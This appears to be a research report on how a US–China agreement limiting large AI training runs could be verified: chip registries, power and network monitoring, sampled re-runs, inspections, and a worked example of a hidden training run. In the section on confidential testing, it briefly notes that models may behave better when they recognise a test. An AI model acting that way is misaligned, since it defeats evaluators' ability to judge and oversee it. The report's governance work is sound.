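A registry also makes it harder to split a forbidden training run among many small sites. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) explains that scattered chips work less efficiently than a single cluster, so a violator needs more of them and leaves a larger gap in the records. A registry helps less if the violator can add older, unregistered chips.

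### Searching for undeclared sites

Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for secret data centres, which they expect to be hard to find. But some chips will be missing from any registry, and monitors would have to look for those using satellite images, electricity records, building permits and reports from insiders. This search would give monitors a list of places to ask about or visit, but they would need more evidence to establish a breach.

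The chance of finding a site depends heavily on its size. The comparison below comes from Koopmanschap and Barten, who assume about one kilowatt per chip, slightly less than in the earlier example, which included cooling.

| Size in H100-equivalents | Power | What an outside observer would see |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Large cooling towers beside a fairly small building, which is unusual |
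| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers like those on a hospital or supermarket |
| 100 | 100 kilowatts | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |

One researcher trained a program to recognise data centres in satellite images. It found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. This is a single study. It used public images, so intelligence agencies can probably do better, but a government trying to conceal a site could make it much harder to recognise. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that monitors could not rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although the upper end of that range would be difficult to hide.

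Electricity records reveal buildings that use the same amount of power day and night, as data centres do. Cryptocurrency mines and some factories also do this, so each match needs checking. The world had an estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts in 2023, few enough to check one by one. It had an estimated 10,000 to 30,000 above 100 kilowatts, but the smaller ones are harder to pick out because millions of ordinary commercial customers use about 100 kilowatts too.

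Whether this is good enough depends on what the agreement bans. Two of the eight proposals would prohibit training runs above 10²⁷ operations, which would take 100,000 H100s more than nine months. The strictest proposal, a draft treaty from MIRI (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would have the United States and China lead a coalition that restricts training and dangerous AI research. It would prohibit runs above 10²⁴ operations, a limit that 100 H100s in a shipping container could reach in about the same time. The draft therefore requires monitoring of any cluster with more than 16 H100s. Satellites could help to police the 10²⁷ limit, but policing the 10²⁴ limit would depend almost entirely on chip records and people.

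Baker and colleagues propose getting information from people through whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and ordinary intelligence work. All three have precedents, and the first two are relatively simple. Intelligence work is more adversarial, and third parties would find its results harder to check. Nobody knows how well any of the three would work against a government that chooses its staff for loyalty. Suppose each person who knows about a secret site has a 2 per cent chance of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does is 87 per cent with 100 people but only 18 per cent with ten, so the smallest sites are hard to find this way too.

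Reviewers might still find signs of a small hidden cluster when its owner needs more computing power. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers a violator who does forbidden research in secret and then uses a large, monitored cluster for the training run. Reviewers could examine training on declared clusters for new methods that nobody has reported developing.

### Checking what declared chips are doing

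The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a simple first step that it considers technically feasible. A developer would notify its government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the data centre's owner would check for this notification before providing the chips. This resembles a chemical declaration, with the data centre's owner as a second source of information.

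Monitors would then check how the chips had been used. A data centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If monitors can confirm what the chips did for 97 per cent of that time, 216,000 chip-hours remain unexplained, enough for about 3 × 10²³ operations. That would be too little to break a limit of 10²⁴ operations in a single month, but unexplained hours at that rate could be enough to break it within four months.

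Another option is to restrict the traffic between chips so that large training runs become impractical. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. They think this would need only minor changes to existing technology, and inspectors would not have to see any code. The method would suit a data centre that only runs finished models, although larger models might not fit in one group.

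### Sealed logs

To account for the chips' time, a monitor needs records that the operator cannot rewrite later. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a device for the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world. It turns all the data passing through into hashes, short digital fingerprints that reveal nothing useful about the contents, and sends only the hashes to the monitor. The operator stores the data. Months later, the monitor can pick a hash at random and ask for the matching data, which the operator sends to a secure facility. The facility repeats the work without showing it to the monitor. If the operator has changed even one character, the hash will not match.

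The design does not need a processor that both sides trust, which matters because neither the United States nor China could easily prove that a chip it supplied had no hidden functions. A passive optical splitter gives the operator a copy of the signal going to the monitor, so the operator can confirm that the signal contains only hashes. Both sides also contribute to the random numbers that the device uses.

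Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, and its parts to be comparatively cheap. Storage could add a good deal to the cost of a full system. Chat services often add about 200 bytes of extra data to each fragment of text they send. A site that sends a million fragments a second would have to store about 17 terabytes of this extra data a day, unless it compressed the records.

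The device makes it hard to send the results of secret work out through the monitored cables, but does not stop the work. Guards or cameras would still be needed to make sure nobody carries the results out on a drive or installs another connection.

### Power meters

A monitor can use power meters without trusting the operator's chips or software. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) measured the current a chip draws and used labelled examples to teach a program to recognise when the chip was training a model. The program was 97 per cent accurate on types of model it had not seen, but it did worse against some attempts to disguise the training.

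Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, took the opposite approach. A program learned the pattern of current supplied to one H200 chip when it was idle or answering requests, then flagged anything different. It detected all 188 bursts of training that Kimpson hid among permitted work, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, 10,000 chips would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour, so a method that works well on one chip could produce too many for inspectors to handle at a data centre. However, one alarm is too few to give a reliable rate, and a monitor could ignore isolated alarms because a large training run would trigger alarms on many chips at once.

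Kimpson also found that the operator could undermine the method by corrupting the initial recording of permitted work. The monitor might then miss training without showing a fault, so inspectors would need to supervise that recording closely. The test used a small model of 168 million parameters and did not include reinforcement learning, which can look more like ordinary use.

A single meter for the whole building would be less intrusive. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), Kimpson, Baker and Graham simulated one that takes at least two readings a second. In a typical large training run, all the chips calculate and then exchange results about once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. Their detector followed this rhythm even when it drifted. It found at least 96 per cent of undisguised training, with false alarms in 1 per cent of five-minute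 observations, or about three a day.

The best disguise tested hid training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute observations. Over a full day, however, the detector caught at least 87 per cent of the disguised runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent per run. In small-scale tests, the disguise also required between 93 and 267 per cent more compute to train an equally good model. A run that would normally take 100 days would therefore take at least 193 on the same chips.

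These results come from simulated power data, and nobody has yet repeated them at a real data centre with thousands of chips. Other work with a similar pattern of power use would also trigger the detector, so an alarm would be a reason to look at the logs rather than evidence of a breach.

### Devices attached to the chips

More precise monitoring would require a device attached to each chip. In one design, a secure processor sits beside the AI chip in a sealed enclosure and can save copies of the chip's memory or control which other chips the AI chip communicates with. If anyone tampers with the enclosure, it destroys the chip. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that engineers could develop and test one version in less than two years and fit it to existing chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* recommends this kind of device for international verification. For domestic rules,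 where operators are more likely to cooperate, it suggests using the counters already built into chips.

### Re-running a random sample of the work

A monitor that repeated all of a data centre's computations would need an equally large data centre, but it can check a random sample instead. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 random checks have a 96 per cent chance of exposing an operator that has falsified 0.1 per cent of its records. The arithmetic is similar for chemical plants, but checking a record takes some computing time rather than a team of inspectors.

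Suppose an operator with 10,000 chips provides one record for each chip-hour in a 30-day month and falsifies some of the records to hide a training run. The table assumes that each chip sustains 400 trillion operations a second and that re-running a false record always exposes it.

| Share of records that are false | Equivalent number of chips | Operations hidden in the month | Checks for a 95% chance of finding a false record |
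|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 10²⁴ | 29 |
| 1% | 100 | 10²³ | 299 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 10²² | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 1 | 10²¹ | 29,956 |

If each check takes one chip-hour, a secure cluster of 16 chips could complete 2,995 checks in about eight days, repeating only 0.04 per cent of the month's work. The number of checks needed depends on the share of records that are false and hardly at all on the size of the data centre. But the same share of false records hides more work at a larger site. With 100,000 chips, falsifying 0.1 per cent of the records would hide 10²³ operations a month.

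In practice, some false records would survive a check. Chips can produce slightly different results when they repeat the same calculation, so the monitor has to allow a margin of error, and a cheater can try to stay within it. If a check exposes a false record only half the time, the monitor needs about twice as many checks. Large training runs are harder to sample than answers to users, because thousands of chips exchange data during the run and a small cluster cannot always repeat one chip's part. Cankaya and colleagues are therefore working on additional logs of the traffic inside the data centre.

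### Testing models without exposing them

An agreement might also require safety tests. A developer would not want to give a foreign inspector its model, and the inspector would not want to reveal the test questions in case the developer trained the model to pass them. Confidential computing, a feature of recent AI chips, can allow the test to run while keeping both secret. The two sides review and approve a testing program. The developer then supplies the encrypted model, the inspector supplies the encrypted questions, and a protected part of the chip runs the program. The program outputs only the agreed result, such as the percentage of dangerous requests that the model refused. A signed hash of the model lets the inspector check that the developer later releases the same one.

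The UN board notes that confidential computing already makes some forms of verification possible but is unlikely to withstand attacks by every state. A government with physical possession of a chip can spend months trying to extract its secrets. The board therefore suggests neutral data centres, which the parties would build and guard together. These centres could also re-run samples of declared work. Joint guarding would mean that neither side had to rely on the other's guards, but both would still have to trust the machines inside. Developers would also be moving their most valuable models to an obvious target for intelligence agencies.

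Chinese experts have shown interest in this kind of approach. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University, Dong proposes tamper-evident records of which model ran, what tools it used and what it did. Dong argues that cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing the model's weights or data. This is possible in principle, but full cryptographic proofs for large models have generally needed far more computation than the work being proved. Confidential computing and sampling need less computation but provide less certainty.

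None of these methods solves the problem of models that behave better when they recognise a test.

### Prototypes from 2026

Engineers began building parts of these systems in 2026. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes the hardware engineering firm's pilot, which combines network taps and re-running on a rack of H200 chips. Amodo also hosted the chip that Kimpson measured. Another company, Lucid Computing, operates a test site with H100 servers inside a research cluster. A government-funded team of experts tries to defeat the monitoring there and publishes what it finds, including failures. The team has technical authority over the test plan, so Lucid can't limit the tests to attacks its equipment is likely to withstand.

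Both descriptions come from the builders and give no detection rates. A single rack also lacks many of the difficulties of a site with 100,000 chips, such as constant repairs, several customers sharing the machines and thousands of cables. None of these prototypes has been tested by two rival governments inspecting each other.

About 40 researchers and representatives of companies and non-profits met in Berkeley, California, to plan further work, as Cankaya reports in *all hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*. They mostly agreed on a first design. The operator would declare its work, monitoring devices outside the chips would record evidence, and a secure cluster with very limited outgoing connections would check it. Small demonstrations could use parts already on sale. But the field was still tiny and short of money and engineers.

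### Where the main reports disagree

The five reports below address different questions, so some of their disagreements are smaller than they look. Baker and colleagues wrote theirs at RAND, a US research organisation, and Harack and colleagues at the University of Oxford. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a Safe AI Forum paper by Chinese and Western authors, appeared on 24 November.

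| Report | How ready the methods are | What to do first |
|---|---|---|
| Baker and colleagues | Methods based on people could start with little preparation; technical ones need significant progress | Build network taps, sensors and small trusted clusters, then run pilots and attack them |
| Harack and colleagues | Existing hardware is enough for some agreements; rules for data centres could be verifiable within a few years | Invest in verification infrastructure |
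| Scher and Thiergart | Probably feasible even at short notice with enough political will, although most of the technology needs years of work | Track and centralise chips, build trusted data centres and sealed processors, protect model weights |
| UN Scientific Advisory Board | Experts disagree about whether hardware-based methods can work between states | Start with audit trails and self-reporting while engineers develop the hardware |
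| Shih and colleagues | The methods vary in maturity | Turn broad goals into claims that someone can check, and do research that both sides trust |

The UN board reports the widest range of estimates. Some experts think verification hardware could be in production at scale within two years for tens of millions of dollars, comparable to what the OPCW spends on verification in one year. Others think it is impossible. Much of this disagreement is probably about who would try to cheat. A sealed device may be enough to stop a company, but a government with its own chip laboratories and years to work on the device is much harder to stop.

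Baker and colleagues would deal with this uncertainty by combining six layers of evidence: security features in the chips, network taps, power and other sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. If three layers each independently missed a violation 30 per cent of the time, all three would miss it less than 3 per cent of the time. But the layers are not fully independent. Network taps and power sensors may both send their data to the same trusted cluster for analysis, so a flaw in that cluster could defeat both.

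Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often replace missing technology. MIRI's draft treaty applies this idea by requiring that chips be moved into monitored facilities. If inspectors cannot tell what some chips are doing, the operator has to switch them off. Checking that a chip is off is much easier than checking what it calculates. A government that expected to lose much of its computing power this way would be less likely to join.

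AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) argues for the most extensive access. American and Chinese inspectors would work inside AI companies in each other's countries. They could read internal messages, code, work logs and computing records, and use AI agents to search them for signs of a violation. The article argues that this requires no new technology and could enforce detailed limits, including a ban on AI systems that develop their successors without human involvement. Inspectors with that much access would probably notice a large forbidden project at a company they were visiting. This access would not help them find a project in a building they did not know about. The article relies on chip sales records, satellites and electricity data for that.

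Such access would also reveal nearly everything the company knows. AI Frontiers replies that determined governments can already steal these secrets, so inspections would change little. That may be true of some training methods, but an inspector with a company login could read everything, including secrets a thief might miss. In Coe and Vaynman's model, this kind of access could easily involve more openness than a deal can survive. Baker, Cankaya and others propose devices meant to provide most of the assurance with much less exposure, and these are worth developing even if an early agreement has to rely on people.

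Rivals would also need to trust equipment they did not design. In 1988, American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites, so both governments could see how well the instruments worked before relying on them. Amodo wants AI verification to follow that example. IFP recommends that Washington use its AI dialogue with Beijing to prepare verification measures, which could include a joint trial. The Berkeley participants found almost nobody in China working on verification for AI treaties. The Safe AI Forum paper shows that some Chinese scholars now study the subject, but a joint trial would also need Chinese engineers and a Chinese data centre.

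## Each mechanism applied to a sample US–China agreement

Daley's reference case is an agreement with two rules. The United States and China must each declare in advance any training run that uses more than a set amount of compute on covered chips, and neither may carry out such a run without declaring it. Either side can still train a model of any size if it declares the run first. Daley thinks both governments might accept this if neither expects a small lead to last and both fear having to mount an emergency response to a surprise. A government that expects its lead to be decisive would rather hide its training runs from its rival.

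National law would require AI companies and cloud providers to keep records they cannot secretly alter. A secretariat run by both governments would compare these records with chip inventories and ask for managed access when the evidence pointed to a breach. Daley leaves out other countries to keep the case simple, but a real agreement would need help from every state that hosts large numbers of covered chips.

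### Where US–China talks stand

During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI risks and open a channel for AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides would use the dialogue to share testing methods and alert each other to serious incidents, as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that no public statement explained who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

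The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that the presidents are due to meet next in Miami in mid-December.

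Neither government has announced a commitment on training runs. The incident channel could also carry declarations of training runs with little extra effort, but each government would still need a way to tell whether the other's declarations were complete.

### An undeclared run

Suppose the agreement sets the threshold at 10²⁶ operations. One government orders a slightly larger run at an unlisted site, lasting from 1 February to 30 April 2028. At the chip speed assumed in the earlier examples, finishing in 90 days takes about 35,000 chips, which would draw roughly 49 megawatts including cooling. The chips leave the declared stock on 1 August 2027 so that engineers have six months to install and test them.

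### State reports and outside information

A yearly report would arrive far too late and would omit the run. Voluntary reports under the Biological Weapons Convention are due by 15 April, according to Wasil and colleagues. If AI reports kept that date and covered the previous calendar year, the report for 2028 would arrive 350 days after the run ended. More frequent reports would also omit the run, but a false report would still have some use. It would commit the government to a position that others could compare with chip records, and make it harder for the government to explain the run later as a misunderstanding.

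People who know about the site could expose it at any time. In 2002, an Iranian opposition group revealed secret nuclear work that had begun several years earlier. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) then investigated and found Iran in breach of its obligations, as Wasil and colleagues recount. But exposure can take many years. The Soviet biological weapons programme began in 1973, and defectors exposed it 16 years later.

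Hundreds of builders, electricians and engineers would know about a site with 35,000 chips. If 300 people each had a 0.5 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one did would be 78 per cent. This assumes they decide independently, but a credible threat of prison would deter all of them at once. The site would also be large enough to recognise in satellite images, unless the government disguised it as a factory.

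### Routine and challenge inspections

Routine inspectors would never visit the unlisted site, but they might notice that chips were missing from listed sites. If the violator had a million registered chips and took 35,000 of them evenly from all its data centres, a random check of 100 chips would have a 97 per cent chance of finding at least one missing. If it took them all from one data centre out of 100, inspectors who visited ten centres a quarter would have only a 10 per cent chance of visiting that one in any given quarter. These checks would not reveal chips that had never been registered, because no registered chips would be missing.

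A challenge inspection would be much faster. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's timetable, inspectors could be inside within five days of notifying the host. The host could not easily remove 35,000 chips and their cooling plant in that time, but it could delete the records of the run in minutes and claim that it had used the chips to serve customers. If the agreement banned only undeclared runs, inspectors might then find the chips but no evidence of a breach. The agreement should therefore require each side to list every large site with covered chips, so that the unlisted building would itself be a violation.

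The government requesting an inspection would still need to know which building to inspect and be willing to accuse the other side of a violation. A yearly quota of inspections that imply no accusation could make governments less reluctant to request them. New START allowed each side up to 18 short-notice inspections a year, but only at declared facilities. An AI quota would also have to cover undeclared buildings, including some that the host considered militarily sensitive.

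### Supply records and the threshold

Supply records could provide evidence before the run began. If the secretariat compared sales records with the chip registry every quarter, and each comparison took a month, chips that disappeared on 1 August would show up as a shortage by 31 October, three months before training started.

A shortage of 35,000 chips might not stand out. Epoch AI's central estimates imply that China had about two million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so the missing chips would be less than 2 per cent of that stock. Inspectors would need a much better inventory than anyone has now to tell a shortage of that size from a counting error. The American stock is larger, so China would have more trouble detecting a US violation of the same size this way. Many of the records also belong to companies in Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands, which might hesitate to share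 them with a body that China helped to run.

A standing technical body would keep the threshold in line with what developers can do, though it would not find the run. At the eight-month halving time used earlier, if the body revised the threshold yearly, a developer could exceed the intended level of ability by the end of each year with little more than a third of the compute that must be declared. If the body revised it quarterly, the developer would need at least 77 per cent.

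Lowering the threshold would make violations harder to detect. A 90-day run just above 10²⁵ operations takes only about 3,500 chips and five megawatts, and the satellite program missed every sampled site in that size range.

The table judges the six mechanisms by the five tests of a verification system, as they apply to this run.

| Mechanism | Can it detect the run? | Likelihood | Speed | Risk of false accusations | Secrets exposed |
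|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State reports | No, the violator writes them | Close to zero | Too slow | Low | Few |
| Outside information | Yes, at any stage | Unknown, and lower in a closed society | Days to decades | High | Whatever the source reveals |
| Routine inspections | Only through chips missing elsewhere | Zero at the site itself | Depends on the date of the next count | Low | Commercial secrets at listed sites |
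| Challenge inspections | Yes, if sites must be listed and someone has the address | High once inside | Five days to enter | Moderate, with a high political cost | Many at a military site |
| Supply records | They can show a shortage of chips, but not where the chips went | Depends on the starting inventory | Possibly before the run | High while inventories are poor | Size and growth of the chip stock |
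| Technical body | No | Does not apply | Yearly or quarterly revisions | Low | Some training methods |

### The calendar

| Mechanism | Earliest useful date | Compared with the run |
|---|---|---|
| Supply records, compared quarterly | 31 October 2027 | 93 days before it starts |
| Outside information | Any time from August 2027, or never | Before, during or years after |
| Routine count, once a year at each listed site | Late January 2028 on average | About when it starts |
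| Challenge inspection, notified on 1 March | 6 March 2028 | 55 days before it ends |
| Yearly state report | 15 April 2029 | 350 days after it ends |
| Yearly threshold revision | No evidence of the run | Threshold up to 2.8 times too high before each revision |

Preparing for a training run takes longer than the run itself, so the mechanisms that track chips and construction have the best chance of giving a warning. Daley argues that discovering a prohibited run after its owner has trained and copied the model provides information but no warning. By that standard, the yearly report gives no warning, and a challenge inspection gives one only if someone requests it early.

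The quieter steps that usually come before an accusation also take time. Under the chemical treaty's timetable, a party that raised its suspicion on the first day of the training run would have to wait 60 days before calling a special session, leaving only a month of training.

### Combining the mechanisms

Supply records can show that chips are missing but not where they are. An informant may know where they are but have no proof. Inspectors can get the proof if somebody gives them an address. In the best case, the secretariat reports the shortage on 31 October and receives an unconvincing explanation by 10 November. Intelligence agencies then look for buildings that have started to draw tens of megawatts day and night, and inspectors arrive before the run begins.

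Combining evidence also reduces false accusations. Suppose only one in 20 tips about a secret site is correct. A chip shortage appears in 70 per cent of cases with a secret site and 10 per cent of cases without one, so finding a shortage raises the probability that a tip is correct from 5 to 27 per cent. If suspicious power use and cooling equipment appear in 80 per cent of cases with a secret site and 10 per cent of cases without one, finding those as well raises it to 75 per cent. These rates are invented, and the calculation assumes the pieces of evidence are independent, but it shows why a government might request an inspection based on three moderate signs when it would not act on any one of them.

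Reports and routine inspections make this possible by establishing how many chips each side has and where they should be. They also make it risky to hide a large run at a listed site, so a violator has to pay for an unlisted one. Uppsala University (2026) proposes a similar combination for an AI treaty organisation, with continuous monitoring, on-site inspection of anomalies and information sharing among many countries. START I let each side keep inspectors at certain facilities around the clock. New START relied on periodic visits instead, which would be too slow to catch a 90-day run.

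A government with unregistered chips, a loyal workforce and a well-disguised building could still evade all six mechanisms. Evasion would be easiest for a government that made its own chips and hid some before the first inventory.

### Who would judge a disputed finding

The accused government would probably deny that any run had taken place. The UN Security Council could not settle the matter, because the United States and China both have vetoes there. A body made up of only the two countries could not settle it by vote either, because neither could outvote the other.

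The START treaties relied on commissions of American and Russian officials who decided by consensus. According to Wasil and colleagues, the two sides resolved their disputes about START I through its commission and ordinary diplomacy. When the United States formally accused Russia of non-compliance with New START in January 2023, that treaty's commission had not met since October 2021. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty the following month.

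A larger body could vote to declare a breach, as OPCW members did with Syria. The United States and China would be reluctant to let smaller states judge them, and either could ignore its decision.

Letting the secretariat determine the facts and each government decide how to respond may be more realistic. The secretariat would publish its findings. An inspection would go ahead unless both governments agreed to cancel it, which would adapt the OPCW's rule for challenge inspections to an agreement with two members. Daley wants the parties to agree in advance on what counts as a significant breach and on the consequences, such as extra inspections or the suspension of access to each other's markets. A government could still invent an accusation as an excuse to leave, but it would then lose the warnings it received from the other side.

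Accurate findings would not guarantee that the agreement survived. The United States left the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran in 2018, and IAEA reports showed that Iran continued to comply at first.

### Lessons from five security agreements

In 2024, Wasil and colleagues drew lessons for AI from the IAEA, the START treaties, the OPCW, the Wassenaar Arrangement and the Biological Weapons Convention. They concluded that inspection and monitoring powers are vital. That holds here, but such powers help only if somebody can find the site. They quote a US ambassador who objected in 2001 that a proposed verification system for biological weapons would still let a cheat "conceal significant efforts in legitimately undeclared facilities". A country conducting the undeclared AI run would exploit the same weakness.

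The lesson that agreements must adapt to new technology applies even more strongly to AI. The OPCW took 13 months to add Novichoks to its list of controlled chemicals after states proposed it. In that time, the compute needed for a given AI ability would fall by about two-thirds. An AI agreement would do better with a formula that lowers its compute threshold automatically unless both governments agree to stop it.

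Wasil and colleagues also expect governments to accept more intrusion when they see more danger. This is plausible, although a government that considers AI very dangerous probably also considers its own AI secrets very valuable. Their point about reserving seats for technologically advanced states matters little in an agreement between two countries, but would become important once others joined.

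The lesson about benefits is harder to apply. The IAEA and the OPCW attract members partly by helping them with peaceful nuclear energy and chemistry, but neither the United States nor China needs much help with AI. The most obvious benefit to offer China would be access to American chips, but the United States tightened its restrictions three days before the Shenzhen meeting. China may also be losing interest in that access, since Bessent said it had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips while it built up its own industry. Benefits might do more to attract the third countries that host data centres.

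Wasil and colleagues' warning about enforcement applies fully to a US–China agreement. International bodies mostly depend on governments to act on their findings, and in this case one of the two governments would be the one accused of a violation.

### Better monitoring and more mistrust

Daley argues that better monitoring can make an agreement harder to reach. Monthly totals of chip use might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and records of failures might reveal how reliable a country's computing is. Combined with satellite images and job advertisements, this data could help a rival predict when the next model will be ready. The rival could also store the data and analyse it later with better AI. A government that fears this will supply less data. The other side then becomes more uncertain, and its domestic critics have a reason to demand greater access, which makes the first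 government more afraid.

Something similar happened in the debate over the nuclear test ban. A bomb exploded in a large underground cavity produces a weaker seismic signal. A country could use this to evade detection, but it was difficult, and nobody knew quite how well it would work. Opponents of the ban emphasised the assumptions most favourable to a cheat, while supporters emphasised the practical problems. Critics of an AI agreement could likewise treat every imaginable way of splitting a training run as proof that the agreement was unverifiable.

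The best reply is to limit what the monitor can learn, which Daley also recommends. Lawfare, a US publication on law and national security, points out that people remember what they see, whereas engineers can write a program that stores and sends only the agreed result. Both sides can read the program before it runs. The non-profit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic have demonstrated such a check on private data from more than one organisation. The partners were cooperating, so the demonstration does not show that the method would withstand a hostile government. Daley notes that other researchers have reduced leaks in six narrow verification tasks, and expects such measures to slow the cycle of mistrust but not end it.

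They would help most at declared data centres. Finding an undeclared site would depend on satellites and informants, which the two governments already use against each other without an agreement.

### The case against any AI arms control

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, oppose any US–China agreement to limit AI. They expect China to cheat while American law obliges US companies to comply. They think China favours limits because it is behind and would gain from slowing everyone else down. They also argue that verification would be impossible because the same model can write a legal brief or a phishing campaign without any visible change. They want the United States to deny China chips, chipmaking tools, cloud access and expertise instead, and cite estimates that US control over these inputs could last five to ten years.

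Distrust between two countries is a reason for them to inspect each other. According to the forum post *If you can't trust then verify*, American inspectors spent two decades outside a Russian missile factory, where they X-rayed any container large enough to hold a banned missile. Russian inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that verification cannot be perfect, but that it can make cheating detectable and its consequences serious enough that each side prefers to comply. Wagman previously ran Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, where regulators also have to work with incomplete information.

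Daley's agreement would count operations whatever their purpose, so inspectors would not need to tell legal briefs from phishing. The difficulty of doing so is a strong objection to rules on how people use AI. The agreement also would not directly slow the leader, because both sides could keep training. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, reviewed three types of nuclear agreement and judged that, with enough preparation, the difficulties of verifying AI rules could fall to levels governments had managed before.

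Denying China chips also requires counting them. Dodge and Hochberg acknowledge that some chips get past current controls, and American officials have to trace smuggled chips without help from the Chinese police. Dodge and Hochberg's historical examples are also mixed. By their account, other governments knew that Germany was violating the Treaty of Versailles but lacked the will to respond, so better monitoring would not have solved the problem.

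Dodge and Hochberg's comparison of the two political systems is more convincing. Employees, journalists and courts could expose an American violation, while their Chinese counterparts would face much greater danger for exposing a Chinese one. If an agreement relied heavily on outside information, American violations would therefore be easier to detect than Chinese ones. The United States would have good reason to insist on chip counts and short-notice inspections as well.

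### Giving up a weapon without a substitute

Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, found no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. Biological weapons fit this pattern, since the United States gave them up in 1969 but kept nuclear weapons as a substitute. The only multilateral approach they see with a strong precedent is stopping a technology from spreading and agreeing rules for its use. They also think governments should reconsider an international monopoly on advanced AI, an idea that many scholars and policymakers favoured for nuclear technology in the 1940s. A monopoly would need less invasive monitoring but might erode national sovereignty.

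Their finding is a serious warning for treaties that would cap AI development, but it applies less to Daley's agreement, which requires each side to disclose its large runs without giving them up. The United States and the Soviet Union set a precedent in 1988, when they agreed to notify each other at least 24 hours before launching a long-range ballistic missile; both kept their missiles. Few technologies have been both militarily powerful and without a substitute, so the absence of examples is also limited evidence of what governments might do. Still, an attempt to turn declarations into a cap later would probably meet much stronger resistance.

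### Joint trials before a treaty

Panda and McKeon (2026), both nuclear policy specialists, argue in *Trust, but P(verify)* that politics has been a greater obstacle to nuclear verification than technology. They still want technical work to begin now, even if an agreement seems unlikely, and propose an exchange between verification experts. They recall the Joint Verification Experiments of 1988, when the American and Soviet flags flew side by side at the Nevada test site.

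Those experiments helped bring into force an agreement that also relied on a threshold. In 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but they disagreed about how accurately each could measure the other's explosions. The treaty took effect only in 1990, after they had tested their methods together and negotiated new verification rules.

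Joint work can also be slow. Daley notes that an international group of scientists spent two decades developing methods for the later ban on all nuclear tests. For AI, he recommends short testing cycles that could start unofficially or in each country separately. The tests would measure what a system detects, what it leaks and how quickly it gives a warning.

A trial could stage a small version of the violation described here. One team would hide a 90-day training run on unlisted machines, and a team from the other country would look for it using agreed records and inspections. If the search took 120 days, both governments would learn that their system was too slow before they signed an agreement.
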